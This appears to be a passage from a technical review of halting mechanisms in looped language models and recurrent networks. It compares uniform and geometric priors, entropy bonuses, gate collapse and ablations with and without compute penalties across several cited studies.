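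*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to much larger models, called Ouro. The two models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and each runs its whole stack of layers (24 and 48, respectively) up to four times. Training used 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks they match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

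Ouro's gate works like PonderNet's, and the last step takes whatever probability remains. The training loss again averages the steps' losses according to the halting distribution, but it subtracts β times the entropy of that distribution instead of adding a KL term for a geometric prior. Zhu and colleagues added this term because, by their account, the gate otherwise drifts to the last step. They also show that it is equivalent to a prior. For a uniform prior over four steps,

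KL(p ‖ uniform) = log 4 − H(p),

and since log 4 is a constant, rewarding entropy and pulling towards the uniform prior produce the same gradient. They chose this prior so that the difficulty of the input would determine the stopping time, without a general preference for less computation.

The table shows what different priors favour in a model limited to four steps. The last column gives the penalty each prior places on computation.

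| Prior | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean steps | Charge per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 2.50 | 0 |
| Geometric, λ_p = 0.1 | 29.1% | 26.2% | 23.6% | 21.2% | 2.37 | 0.11β |
| Geometric, λ_p = 0.3 | 39.5% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 2.07 | 0.36β |
| Geometric, λ_p = 0.5 | 53.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 1.73 | 0.69β |
| Geometric, λ_p = 0.9 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 2.30β |

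A step limit can greatly lower the mean of a geometric prior. With λ_p at 0.1, a limit of four steps lowers the mean from 10 steps to 2.37. For the halting head tested in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, a limit of eight steps lowers the prior's mean from four steps to about three.

The uniform prior doesn't penalize extra computation, but it can still shorten it. If all four steps have the same loss, the prior pulls the average stopping step towards 2.5, whether the gate initially stops nearly always at step 1 or nearly always at step 4. A drop from four steps to three in a model trained like Ouro is therefore not evidence that training reduces computation on its own. Training two networks, one starting from each of these extremes, would be more informative, because the prior should bring both to the same average. A geometric prior can also lengthen a computation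 that is shorter than the prior's mean, but it always gives an earlier step more probability than a later one.

The entropy bonus has little effect when the gate is very close to 0 or 1, so it is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. With two steps, the entropy term's slope is βz·p(1 − p), where z is the gate's logit and p its output. This is about 0.2β at a logit of 1, 0.03β at 5 and less than 0.001β at 10.

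Zhu and colleagues began with eight steps and a β of 0.1. After sudden jumps in the loss, they reduced the limit to four steps and also lowered β to 0.05, partly to let the model depart more freely from the uniform prior. By the formula above, if step 4's loss is 0.1 lower than step 3's, step 4 should be 2.7 times as probable as step 3 with β at 0.1 and 7.4 times as probable with β at 0.05.

Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (*CHASE*, 2026) tested several entropy weights when they added Ouro's gate to looped versions of Mamba, a language model that carries a running state instead of looking back over the text. The halting distribution collapsed when the weight was too small, and they warn that too large a weight would constrain it too much. They chose a weight of 0.25, aiming for an entropy of about 1.0 (the maximum for four steps is 1.39) and an expected step count of about 3.2. They wanted more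 probability on the later steps because those were more accurate.

These targets are close to where the gate started. Yu and colleagues initialized its bias to −2, which gives outputs of about 0.12, an entropy of 0.97 and 3.3 expected steps. An average of 3.2 steps is therefore weak evidence that training found a good stopping time, although the gate may have learned to treat tokens differently.

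### Comparing uniform and geometric priors

Zhu and colleagues compared the priors in looped models with 776 million parameters and a limit of four steps. They trained on 20 billion tokens with a uniform prior and with geometric priors whose λ_p ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, keeping everything else the same. The uniform prior gave the lowest training loss, and the gap between it and the geometric priors grew as λ_p increased. The loss also fluctuated more with geometric priors late in training.

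Part of this gap arises because the loss is an average over steps, weighted by the halting distribution. A prior that moves probability to the weaker early steps therefore raises the loss even if no step has become worse. It is more useful to compare models at the same average number of steps, and there the models trained with the uniform prior were more accurate. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a strong geometric prior leaving the later steps with too little training. If they are right, favoring fewer steps during training can produce a model that makes worse use of whatever computation it gets.

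*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reached the same conclusion about strong geometric priors but a different one about the uniform prior. It weighted each step's loss by a fixed prior and tested geometric priors with parameters of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With a large parameter, nearly all the weight fell on the first step, the later steps got worse, and further computation stopped helping. The uniform prior gave useful early exits only at a higher average number of steps, and the best results came from a moderate preference for early steps. The best prior may therefore depend on the task and on how many steps the designer wants to save.

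### Training the gate alone

After training the whole model, Zhu and colleagues freeze everything except the gate and train it to judge whether more computation is worthwhile. For each token they calculate the improvement I, which is how much one step lowers the loss compared with the step before. If the loss rises, they set I to zero. The gate's target probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005)).

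Improvements of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1 give targets of 0.5, 0.90 and 0.99, respectively. In their formula, the gate after a step is trained on the improvement from that step. Yu and colleagues instead use the improvement from the next step, which is closer to what the gate has to predict.

The threshold of 0.005 acts as a small penalty on compute. In the two-step calculation from the introduction, a penalty of τ makes the network stop earlier whenever the second step lowers the loss by less than τ. The gate-only stage has the same break-even point, with τ at 0.005, so a step that lowers the loss by 0.003 gets a target below one half even though it improves the prediction. Zhu and colleagues describe this stage as balancing improvement against additional compute. Their uniform prior includes no general preference for speed, but the gate-only stage reintroduces one.

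The gate's training target only approximates a true penalty on each step. Because I is never negative, the target never falls below 0.44, even for a step that does nothing. If no step brought any improvement, the targets would give an average of 1.71 steps. With the threshold at zero instead of 0.005, the average would be 1.88, so in that case early stopping comes mostly from the shape of the formula rather than from the threshold. Noise has the opposite effect and encourages the gate to continue. Suppose a step raises the loss by 0.1 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, and the gate cannot tell the two halves apart. The step is useless on average, so an ordinary penalty would favour stopping, but the targets are 0.44 and 0.99, and the gate learns to continue about 71 percent of the time.

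This stage does make models stop earlier. Yu and colleagues used the same threshold and slope on four models. When the models exited at a cumulative stopping probability of 0.8, the average selected step fell from 4.00 to between 3.00 and 3.29, and perplexity hardly changed. At a cumulative probability of 0.2, one model went from 2.38 steps to 1.92, and its perplexity rose from 16.2 to 18.1. These results are consistent with a penalty on compute, but isolating the effect of the 0.005 threshold would require a run with the threshold at zero.

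The second stage also made Ouro's gate better at choosing which questions needed more computation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the smaller model at an average of 2.5 steps scored about 64 percent before this stage and 66 percent after it. Zhu and colleagues say that even the first gate substantially outperformed a fixed number of steps. But with fixed steps the model scored 60.4 percent after two and 66.7 percent after three. Picking half of the questions at random for two steps and giving the rest three would therefore score about 63.6 percent, almost as much as the first gate. (These are selected steps. As *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) notes, Ouro's released code always runs all four and uses the gate only to choose which output to read.)

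### A prior for each token or for the average

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the gate distinguishes so little between easy and hard tokens. Ouro's training pulls each token's halting distribution separately towards the uniform prior. The penalty falls as a token's halting probability is spread more evenly over all the steps, whether the token is easy and needs one step or hard and needs four.

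Their remedy is to average the halting distributions of all tokens in a training batch and to apply the KL term only to that average. Suppose four tokens stop with certainty after one, two, three and four steps. Their average is exactly uniform, so the penalty is zero. Under Ouro's version each of them has the maximum KL divergence, log 4, or about 1.39. In general,

average of KL(p_i ‖ prior) = KL(average p ‖ prior) + average of KL(p_i ‖ average p),

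where p_i is the halting distribution of token i. The last term measures how much the tokens differ from one another. A prior on every token therefore penalises exactly what adaptive computation is for, and a prior on the average does not.

In the released Ouro models, Mishra and colleagues found that nearly all tokens stopped at step 2 or 3, depending on the exit threshold, and almost none at step 1. Most tokens stopped at the same step as the previous token. Changing the threshold mainly changed the stopping step for the whole text.

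They then trained models with 160 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, using each version of the penalty with three priors. The uniform prior had a mean of 2.5 steps, the geometric prior had a mean of 2.07, and the Poisson-based prior, which slightly favours the second step over the first, had a mean of 2.16. The table shows how often neighbouring tokens in sample passages of 2,048 tokens stopped at least two steps apart.

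| Prior | Applied to every token | Applied to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.9% | 13.2% |
| Geometric | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Poisson | 0.2% | 19.2% |

With the prior on the average, the number of steps also seemed to vary with how hard the next word was to guess. In one passage, the model took one step to get from "lack" to "of", which was easy to guess, and four to get from "of" to "funding". Mishra and colleagues inferred this link from reading a few samples, so it is less certain than the difference in spread.

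With the Poisson prior, both versions ended at an average of about three steps, well above the prior's mean. Mishra and colleagues had kept β low for most of training because an earlier model with a constant β of 0.1 had done all its computation in the first step. They note that the prior had not taken full effect by the end. Applying the prior to the average therefore changed which tokens got the computation much more than it changed the total.

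## What happens when computation costs nothing in training

The most direct way to test whether training reduces computation without being told to is to train the same network with and without a penalty on computation, then compare how many steps it takes before halting. Few researchers have run this comparison to answer that question, but several have run it as an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to find out what it contributes.

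### Sudoku with and without a ponder cost

The most useful comparison is in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, in which Grigory Sapunov trained a small universal transformer on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The network has 3.2 million parameters and a single layer, which it can apply up to 18 times. It reads a grid with 17 to 24 digits filled in and predicts all 81 cells at once, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right. The network also has memory tokens, extra learned vectors that it can use as scratch space, and it never learned the task without them. Halting works as in ACT, with a separate stopping time for each token. The halting gate starts with a bias of −3, so the untrained network runs all 18 steps.

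Sapunov trained six networks with 16 memory tokens. Three had no ponder cost, and three had a ponder cost of τ = 0.001 that he phased in over the first 20,000 of about 60,000 updates. He trained another network with the full ponder cost from the first update.

| Ponder cost (τ) | Runs | Average steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 17.1 (range 16.4 to 18.0) | 56.9% |
| 0.001, phased in | 3 | 11.4 | 57.0% |
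| 0.001 from the start | 1 | 3.7 | 3.8% |

He tested the networks on samples of 12,800 puzzles, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the first two rows don't differ measurably in accuracy. A solution that was a third shorter and equally accurate therefore existed, but none of the three runs without a step penalty found it. One would expect a speed prior to show up in a case like this. A penalty of 0.001 per step was enough to produce the shorter solution, though removing 5.7 steps reduced the loss by less than 0.006. If gradient descent exerted any speed pressure of its own here, it was weaker than the pressure from that penalty.

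Applying the full computation penalty from the start ruined the only run in which it was tested, probably for the same reason that PonderNet failed with a λ_p of 0.9: nothing counteracts the penalty before the network has learned anything.

The later steps may still have been useful, however, because networks with equal accuracy can differ in loss. When Sapunov ran the trained networks past the limit of 18 steps, most gained four to six percentage points in accuracy before levelling off by step 28. One network trained with the phased-in penalty on computation rose from 52 percent at the limit to 66 percent at 36 steps. The task loss may therefore have favoured using every available step in the networks trained without the penalty.

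In the runs with 32 memory tokens, two of the three networks trained without a penalty on computation solved exactly 57.4 percent of the puzzles, one in an average of 15.5 steps and the other in 18.0. The third solved 54.4 percent in about 17.6 steps. The slower of the two tied networks ended at the step limit after about 60,000 updates, which suggests that training doesn't favor the faster of two equally accurate solutions. But the two networks started from different random weights, and there may be no gradual path from one solution to the other along which the loss never rises. Adding a penalty did shorten the computation further. The starting weights that led to 15.5 steps without a penalty led to 10.3 steps with one, and accuracy was nearly the same at 56.9 percent.

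Fewer steps also do not always mean less computation. With the phased-in penalty, a network with 64 memory tokens took 8.3 steps on average and one with 8 memory tokens took 11.6. But the first network processed more tokens at each step, so it used about 16 percent more computation in total.

### Uncharged networks that stopped early

Some of Sapunov's networks did come to use far fewer steps without a training penalty on computation. Three networks without memory tokens went from 18 steps to between 6.9 and 8.5, but they solved only 2.5 percent of the puzzles. Runs that failed with 4 or 64 memory tokens also ended at around seven steps.

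In four runs with the phased-in penalty, the average number of steps fell from 18 to between five and seven within about ten updates. If the penalty grew linearly, it was still below 0.000001 per step at that point, far too small to have caused the drop. Weight decay also acts too slowly to have caused it in ten updates.

A small gradient could be enough to move the gate this quickly. At the start each gate output is about 0.05, so 18 of them add up to only 0.85 and the network runs to the limit. If the outputs rise to 0.15, which requires the logit to rise from −3 to about −1.7, the network stops after seven steps. The gate reads 512 inputs, and with the learning rate Sapunov used, Adam can change each of the gate's weights by roughly 0.003 in ten updates. If the inputs are about 1 in size and all the changes raise the logit, it rises by about 1.5.

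Networks whose gates started at two steps rose to the same five to seven, so training seems to have moved the gate towards an intermediate number of steps, rather than applying the native speed pressure that the fall alone would suggest. ACT's averaging may favour more than two steps, because blending several poor answers can lower the loss. Running an untrained layer 18 times may also make the last states worse than the earlier ones, which would favour fewer than 18. Checking these explanations would require the loss at each step. The networks that learned the task did not stay at five to seven steps. In the four runs above, the average rose again once additional steps had become useful, even though the charge was growing.

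### Language and audio models

The later steps of a looped language model often barely change the loss. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter design and a limit of eight steps. After 124,000 updates, the loss stopped improving at the third or fourth step, and each of steps five to eight changed it by about 0.01 or less. The gate still spread its halting probability evenly over steps four to eight, so the model's expected number of steps was about six, although stopping at four would have given almost the same loss.

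Marchenko and colleagues' training loss has no compute penalty, but like Ouro's it includes an entropy bonus, with a β of 0.1. This bonus itself favours spreading the probability over steps with similar losses, so the even spread does not show that gradient descent has no bias towards halting early. The even spread does limit how strong that bias could be. By the formula for the best halting distribution, a bias equivalent to a penalty of 0.01 per step would make each step about 10 percent less probable than the one before, so step eight would have only two thirds of step four's probability. With a bias equivalent to 0.001 per step, it would have 96 percent, and nobody could detect that difference in a single run. They had only one run for each configuration, so the Sudoku comparison is the more sensitive test.

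They also trained a larger model with a limit of four steps on far more text. After 1.26 trillion tokens, its probabilities of stopping at steps one to four were 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30, which gives an expected 2.75 steps. Each probability changed by less than 0.01 over the next 200 billion tokens, so the model was not slowly drifting towards earlier stopping. In some of their four-step runs, however, the gate collapsed onto the first step early in training.

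*AdaPonderLM* (2026) tested weaker and stronger penalties on computation in a 70-million-parameter language model. With a weak penalty, the gates often skipped almost nothing, which the paper attributes to a lack of incentive to stop early. But the full computation also performed slightly better, and doubling the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the loss from 2.7425 to 2.7455. The experiments did not include a penalty of zero, and even this small difference in loss favors more computation during training.

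Lee and Qi (2026), in *AdaLoop*, trained a model that answers questions about speech, sounds and music, both with and without a penalty on computation. The model has a looped block, with an ACT gate and a limit of eight steps, between the part that processes audio and a language model. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, it took 3.8 steps on average and answered 63.1 percent of the questions correctly, averaged over three benchmarks. Without the penalty, it answered 62.3 percent correctly and, they write, used more steps even for trivial questions.

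If the difference in accuracy is real, training without a penalty on steps failed to find a solution that was faster and more accurate on new questions. However, Lee and Qi do not report how many steps the model trained without the penalty took or how many training runs they did, and a gap of 0.8 points could be chance. Their penalty formula also uses the integer step count, which has no gradient, so in practice they presumably used Graves's remainder or something similar. Lowering the limit to four steps reduced accuracy by the same 0.8 points, which suggests that some questions needed more than four steps.

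*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* compared a uniform prior, which does not penalize extra steps, with a geometric prior, which does. It trained the gates together with the network, on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations and a limit of six steps. Over three runs, the simplest gate needed an average of 4.49 steps to get 95 percent of the answers right with the uniform prior, and 2.80 with a geometric prior whose λ_p was 0.3. But the networks with the geometric prior did not reach 98 percent at any number of steps, while those with the uniform prior did, so the penalty did more than remove unnecessary steps. The paper chose the best β separately for each prior, so the prior may not account for the whole difference.

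### Recurrent networks that skip updates

The strongest apparent counterexample is Skip RNN, whose gate either updates the network's state or copies it forward. On the addition task from the introduction, an LSTM with this gate skipped about a fifth of its updates without a penalty on updates. Campos and colleagues also compared training with and without a penalty on four other tasks. These were detecting whether a wave repeats every five to six milliseconds, judging whether a film review is positive, recognising the action in a short video clip, and labelling the actions in each frame of a longer video. The table gives the share of possible updates that each network made without a penalty and with a penalty of 0.0001 per update.

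| Task | Network | Updates, no charge | Updates, with charge | Score, no charge | Score, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, 100 samples | LSTM | 56% | 13% | solved | solved |
| Wave, 100 samples | GRU | 74% | 24% | solved | solved |
| Wave, 200 samples | LSTM | 74% | 10% | solved | solved |
| Wave, 200 samples | GRU | 84% | 11% | solved | solved |
| Film reviews, 400 words | LSTM | 92% | 47% | 86.6% | 86.2% |
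| Film reviews, 400 words | GRU | 100% | 79% | 86.6% | 85.3% |
| Short clips, 250 frames | LSTM | 56% | 3% | 74.9% | 79.0% |
| Short clips, 250 frames | GRU | 50% | 9% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Longer videos | LSTM | 100% | 100% | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Longer videos | GRU | 92% | 58% | 8.9 | 8.8 |

The scores for the longer videos are mean average precision, where higher is better. The results for waves and reviews are averages over four runs. The video results are reported without a spread between runs, so each may come from a single run.

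On the short clips, both networks skipped about half of the frames, even though training didn't penalize them for using frames. Skipping raised the LSTM's accuracy from 67.1 percent to 74.9 percent, which could explain why it learned to skip. The GRU's accuracy hardly changed (79.1 percent with every frame and 79.6 percent with about half of them), so its result looks much more like a tendency to use less computation.

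The design of the gate makes this less convincing. The network starts by using every frame, so the number of updates can only fall, and even a gate that drifted at random would end up skipping some frames. A tiny change in the gate can also halve the computation, because after each update the network adds up the gate's outputs and updates again once the total reaches 0.5. If the output is 0.51, it uses every frame, while at 0.49 it uses every second one. Both networks ended up using close to half the computation they started with.

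Skipping also made training faster, since the gradient had to pass back through fewer updates. This speedup does not itself push the gate towards skipping, because the gate's gradient depends on how the current loss would change, not on any benefit to later learning.

The wave task is better evidence because every network solved it with more than 99 percent accuracy. The LSTM made about 56 updates when trained without a penalty on updates and only 13 with one, so most of the 56 were unnecessary. Campos and colleagues also sampled the same 100-millisecond signal twice as often. The task didn't require the extra samples, but the LSTM trained without the penalty went from 56 updates to 148. With the penalty, it went only from 13 to 20. They suggest that many patterns of skipping solve the task and that, without a penalty, nothing makes the network learn a particular one. The number of updates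 also varied a lot between runs without the penalty, with standard deviations of 17 and 27 at the two sampling rates.

The same pattern is stronger in the longer videos. Without a penalty, the LSTM used all of the roughly 173 frames in an average video. With a penalty of 0.001, it used 42 and got the same score, 8.32. But a penalty of 0.0001 did not make it skip any frames. A network that uses every frame without a penalty may therefore still be under some pressure to use fewer, but too little to move its gate past the threshold.

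### Faster stopping from other parts of the objective

Marchenko and colleagues also saw a gate move sharply towards earlier steps without any penalty for computation when they trained their larger model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the updates raise the probability of the better answers and lower that of the worse ones. The average probability of using the fourth and last step fell from 0.29 to 0.03 in about 100 updates.

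They attribute this to how the objective treats wrong answers. In all 140 updates of the run, later steps gave the model's own written answers a higher probability than earlier steps did. When an answer was wrong, training could therefore make it less probable by moving weight to the earlier steps, without improving the mathematics. This meant that the choice of step affected the objective, which unintentionally rewarded stopping early on wrong answers.

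After this run, the model got 41.8 percent of the problems right on a standard test. A second run blocked the gradient from reaching the gate, and the last step kept its probability of about 0.29. That model got 74.6 percent right. The second run also changed several other settings, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* also used a reinforcement learning method, but only to learn when to stop. For each training example, the network samples a stopping step from its halting distribution and calculates the loss at that step alone. The update makes that step more probable if the loss is lower than the recent average, and less probable if it is higher. Averaged over many samples, this gives the same gradient as the two-step calculation in the introduction, so when the steps have equal loss, the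 task loss does not move the gate toward stopping or continuing. The objective includes an entropy bonus but no penalty for computation.

The paper trained 32 such networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, with a limit of 20 steps. The learned halting distribution varied with the number of digits and did not concentrate on a single step. This is further evidence against Graves's expectation that an unconstrained network will compute for as long as possible.

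The networks may have halted early on short sums without any preference for finishing quickly. Each example trains the network's answer only at the step drawn for it, so the answer may become right around the steps the gate already selects most often and stay wrong at later ones. Those early steps then have the lowest loss, so training pushes the gate to select them even more often.

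## How the gate and the steps train each other

In PonderNet and Ouro, the halting distribution determines where the network stops and also weights each step's loss during training, so a step with a low halting probability gets little training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* points out that the gate in such a design changes the answers it chooses between. This feedback can move nearly all the probability onto a single step, whether the first, the last or one in between, even when training doesn't penalize computation.

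### Why a small lead grows

The two-step calculation in the introduction treated the losses as fixed. In a real network they fall during training, and how fast each one falls depends on the gate. With the training loss pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂ and p = σ(z), the slope for the gate's logit z is p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₂), so p rises only while step 1 has the lower loss. For the rest of the network, the gradient is

p∇L₁ + (1 − p)∇L₂,

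where ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ are the gradients of the two losses. If p is 0.9, step 1's loss counts nine times as much as step 2's in every update.

A simplified example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each round of training lowers a step's loss by 0.2 times that step's weight, and moves z downhill by five times the slope. In case A, the gate starts by giving the two steps equal weight, and step 1 has a slightly lower loss. In case B, the gate starts by giving step 1 more weight, but step 2 has the lower loss.

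| Rounds | A: p | A: L₁ | A: L₂ | B: p | B: L₁ | B: L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0.73 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3.38 | 3.82 | 0.22 | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 3.36 | 2.14 |

In case A, step 1's lead grows from 0.2 to 1.2, and the network ends up stopping after step 1 almost every time. In case B, step 2's lead at first shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.35, because step 1 still gets most of the training. In the third round p drops below one half, and from then on step 2's lead grows. If that lead had started at only 0.1, step 2 would have fallen behind in the second round, and the gate would have shifted back towards step 1. The gate's starting value can therefore determine which step the network ends up favouring.

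A tie between the losses doesn't last either, unless p is exactly one half. If p is 0.6, the gate doesn't move at first, but step 1 gets 60 percent of the training, so its loss falls below step 2's and the gate then shifts toward step 1. If p is 0.4, the same thing happens in favour of step 2. This calculation doesn't include the number of steps, so it gives short computations no advantage over long ones.

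In practice the feedback is usually weaker than in the example. The steps of a looped network share their parameters, so training one step often improves the others too. Losses also fall more slowly as they get lower, which helps a less-trained step catch up. If each step had its own parameters, Adam would cancel much of the disadvantage of a low gate weight, because it rescales each parameter's updates. In a loop, however, Adam rescales the sum of the steps' gradients, so the step with the larger gate weight still has more influence on the direction of the update.

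### Collapse onto the last step

Zhu and colleagues describe this feedback only as a push towards more steps. At first, they write, more steps usually lower the loss, so the gradient moves probability towards the later steps. Those steps then get more training and improve further, so they gain still more probability, until the network always runs the maximum number of steps. They added the entropy bonus to Ouro's loss to prevent this. Mishra and colleagues likewise write that a gate trained without such a term puts all its probability on the last step.

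One run by Mishra and colleagues fits this account. They raised the weight of the prior slowly, and while it was still low, most tokens stopped at the fourth and last step. Later, when the weight was higher, most of them quickly switched to the third step. The prior in this run favoured early steps, so it could have caused the switch but not the earlier tendency to stop at step 4.

This account requires the later steps to already give better results than the earlier ones when the feedback begins. That is plausible once a network can make use of repetition, since each step starts from the result of the one before. It is much less certain early in training, when applying an untrained block four times may distort the input more than applying it once. Zhu and colleagues mention that adaptive exits tend to collapse to shallow depths as well as to overuse long loops.

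### Collapse onto the first step

Marchenko and colleagues saw the opposite in their four-step models, where the gate sometimes collapsed onto the first step early in training. They compared entropy bonus weights of β = 0.05 and β = 0.15, each with and without a warm-up that gradually raised the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, over the first 1,000 updates. They also tried two more values of β without a warm-up.

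| β | Warm-up | Probability of stopping after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | reached 1.00 and stayed there until the run ended after 2,267 updates |
| 0.05 | yes | stayed near 0.9 for about 500 updates, recovered by about update 1,500 |
| 0.10 | no | reached 1.00, recovered by about update 1,000 |
| 0.15 | no | came close to 1, recovered within about 1,000 updates |
| 0.15 | yes | never came close to a collapse |
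| 0.50 | no | peaked at 0.66 after the first 50 updates |

The training loss contained no penalty on computation, so a penalty can't have caused these collapses. The entropy bonus worked against them, since it pulls the probability of stopping after step 1 towards 0.25. The formula for the best halting distribution gives a probability of 0.99 only if the later steps' losses are higher than step 1's by about 0.28 when β is 0.05, and by about 0.85 when β is 0.15. Gaps of that size are plausible at the start of training, since a model that guesses evenly among the 49,152 tokens in this vocabulary has a loss of 10.8, and most of these models were at about 2.4 after 2,000 updates.

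The warm-up probably helps because it keeps the gate from moving far while the differences between the steps are still a poor guide to which one will be best. The gate has 2,048 inputs. If each has a magnitude of about 1, Adam at the full learning rate of 0.0003 can move the gate's logit by as much as 6 in ten updates, enough to take the gate from 0.5 to above 0.99. With a warm-up that starts near zero, the first ten updates can move the logit by only about 0.03.

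The collapse was not visible in the loss. After 2,000 updates, the run that was still collapsed had a loss of 2.38, while the recovered runs with β at 0.10 and 0.15 had losses of 2.36 and 2.39. The model that used one step was predicting text about as well as the models that spread their predictions over four. The recovery was therefore probably due more to the entropy bonus than to any large advantage of the later steps. A gate very close to 1 also receives almost no gradient, which may be why the run with the weakest bonus stayed collapsed.

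The later steps became useful with more training. Between updates 5,000 and 6,000, the probability of stopping after step 1 averaged 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20 in the runs with β at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50. All three are below 0.25, so the task loss was now pushing the gate away from step 1. If the gates were close to their best distributions, step 1's loss was higher than the later steps' by roughly 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14. These estimates are fairly close, although β varies by a factor of five. In the runs with β at 0.10 and 0.15, the gate first put almost all its probability on step 1 and then moved away from it, although the objective stayed the same.

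A permanent collapse would have reduced the model's accuracy. A model that always stops after one step trains as an ordinary transformer with 24 layers, and Marchenko and colleagues trained such a transformer on the same data. It solved 69 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, while the looped model solved 83 percent with four steps. The shorter computation was therefore ahead early in training but worse in the end.

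This also suggests why Zhu and colleagues were more concerned about the last step. They used a warm-up and began with β at 0.1, a combination that would probably have prevented a lasting collapse onto step 1 in the experiments above. They lowered β to 0.05 only after training on trillions of tokens, which gave the later steps time to become useful.

Marchenko and colleagues saw the clearest link between the gate and the losses when they turned an existing language model into a looped one. They started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model trained to answer after a single pass, and ran all of its layers up to three times. Initially, steps 2 and 3 were much worse than step 1, and the gate gave step 1 a probability above 0.9. Step 1 was ahead because of its earlier training, so there is no need to assume a preference for short computations.

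### When the later steps do nothing

A different kind of collapse occurred in the early run by Mishra and colleagues with a constant β of 0.1, where the model did all its work in the first of its four steps. When they compared the state before and after each step, the difference was large for the first step and nearly zero for the other three. All four steps use the same weights, so the block must have learned to change a fresh input a great deal but leave an already processed one almost unchanged.

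They then trained without the prior for 500 million tokens before raising β to 0.1 over the next 500 million. The model collapsed as soon as they introduced the prior. They finally avoided the problem by raising β from zero to 0.01 over the first 5 billion tokens, then to 0.02 by 10 billion and to 0.05 by 20 billion.

This only appears to contradict Marchenko and colleagues, who needed a stronger entropy bonus to prevent a collapse. The bonus opposes the kind of collapse in which the gate always stops at the first step, but not the kind in which the later steps do nothing. In that second kind, all four steps have the same loss, so the halting distribution can be perfectly even without increasing the loss.

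The bonus can encourage this second kind of collapse. Suppose a network needs all four steps to produce a good answer. With a uniform prior, it can put all its probability on step 4, which adds β log 4 to its loss, or 0.14 when β is 0.1. If it spreads the probability out instead, the poor early answers count towards its loss. A network that finishes its work in the first step has neither problem. Using all four steps is therefore guaranteed to lower the total loss only if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.14, which a small model may not achieve early in training. When β is 0.01, the required reduction is only 0.014. This would explain why the slow increase worked.

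The uniform prior rewards early answers here, even though it does not penalize steps. The run by Mishra and colleagues is therefore not evidence that training reduces computation on its own. The timing of the second collapse also suggests that the prior was the cause.

### Collapse during reinforcement learning

Marchenko and colleagues say their gate collapsed during reinforcement learning because training could make wrong answers less probable by shifting weight to the earlier steps. One can tell whether anything in the objective rewarded stopping early only by looking at where the loss came from.

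*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) introduces a training method for looped language models. Each correct answer receives a reward of 1 and each incorrect answer receives 0. An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the average reward for the group of answers to the same problem, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training changes the answer's probability at every step of the loop in proportion to this advantage, and the halting distribution can be used to weight the steps. A further term in the training objective keeps the last step's predictions close to those of the original model.

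This objective does not penalize steps or reward stopping early, but it does train the early steps to predict correct answers. Williams and Tureci hope this will help the model settle on an answer sooner. Their formula for the gradient treats the weights of the steps as fixed numbers, so it does not directly train the gate. But their formula for the loss contains the same weights, and software that differentiates this loss will also adjust the gate unless the programmer blocks that part of the gradient. Marchenko and colleagues did not block it in the run that collapsed.

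In a model with two steps, let p be the weight of step 1, A the advantage of an answer, and log P₁ and log P₂ the logarithms of the probabilities that the two steps give it. The slope for the gate's logit is then

−A · p(1 − p)(log P₁ − log P₂).

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.5 and −0.4 and p is one half. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the slope is −0.025, so gradient descent raises p and shifts weight to step 1. For a correct answer with an advantage of 1, the slope is 0.025, and the weight shifts to step 2.

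The explanation by Marchenko and colleagues is incomplete. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so the two effects cancel if the later steps raise the probability of right and wrong answers equally. Something must have made the wrong answers count for more. For example, the later steps may have raised their probability more, or the wrong answers may have been longer and the loss may have given long answers more weight. Measuring the gap between the steps separately for right and wrong answers would help decide between these possibilities.

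The shift started slowly and then sped up, as one would expect from feedback. The last step's probability fell only from 0.29 to 0.21 in the first 60 updates, then to 0.05 by update 95. The model saved no computation overall. Its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 6,500 by update 120, when three quarters of them hit the length limit, and the average reward fell from 0.69 to 0.23 over the last part of the run. In Williams and Tureci's method, the model always writes its answers with the last step, whatever the gate's output. The gate had therefore moved most of the training away from the step that wrote the answers, which may have contributed to the decline.

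### Keeping every step in training

The most direct remedy is to guarantee each step a minimum weight in the loss. Marchenko and colleagues did this when converting the Qwen model. They replaced the usual average of the losses with

(1 − ε) Σ p_n L_n + (ε/T) Σ L_n,

where T is the step limit. With ε at 0.05 and a limit of three steps, each step keeps a weight of at least 0.0167, however small its halting probability becomes. The gate still determines where the model stops, and the entropy bonus still applies to the original halting distribution.

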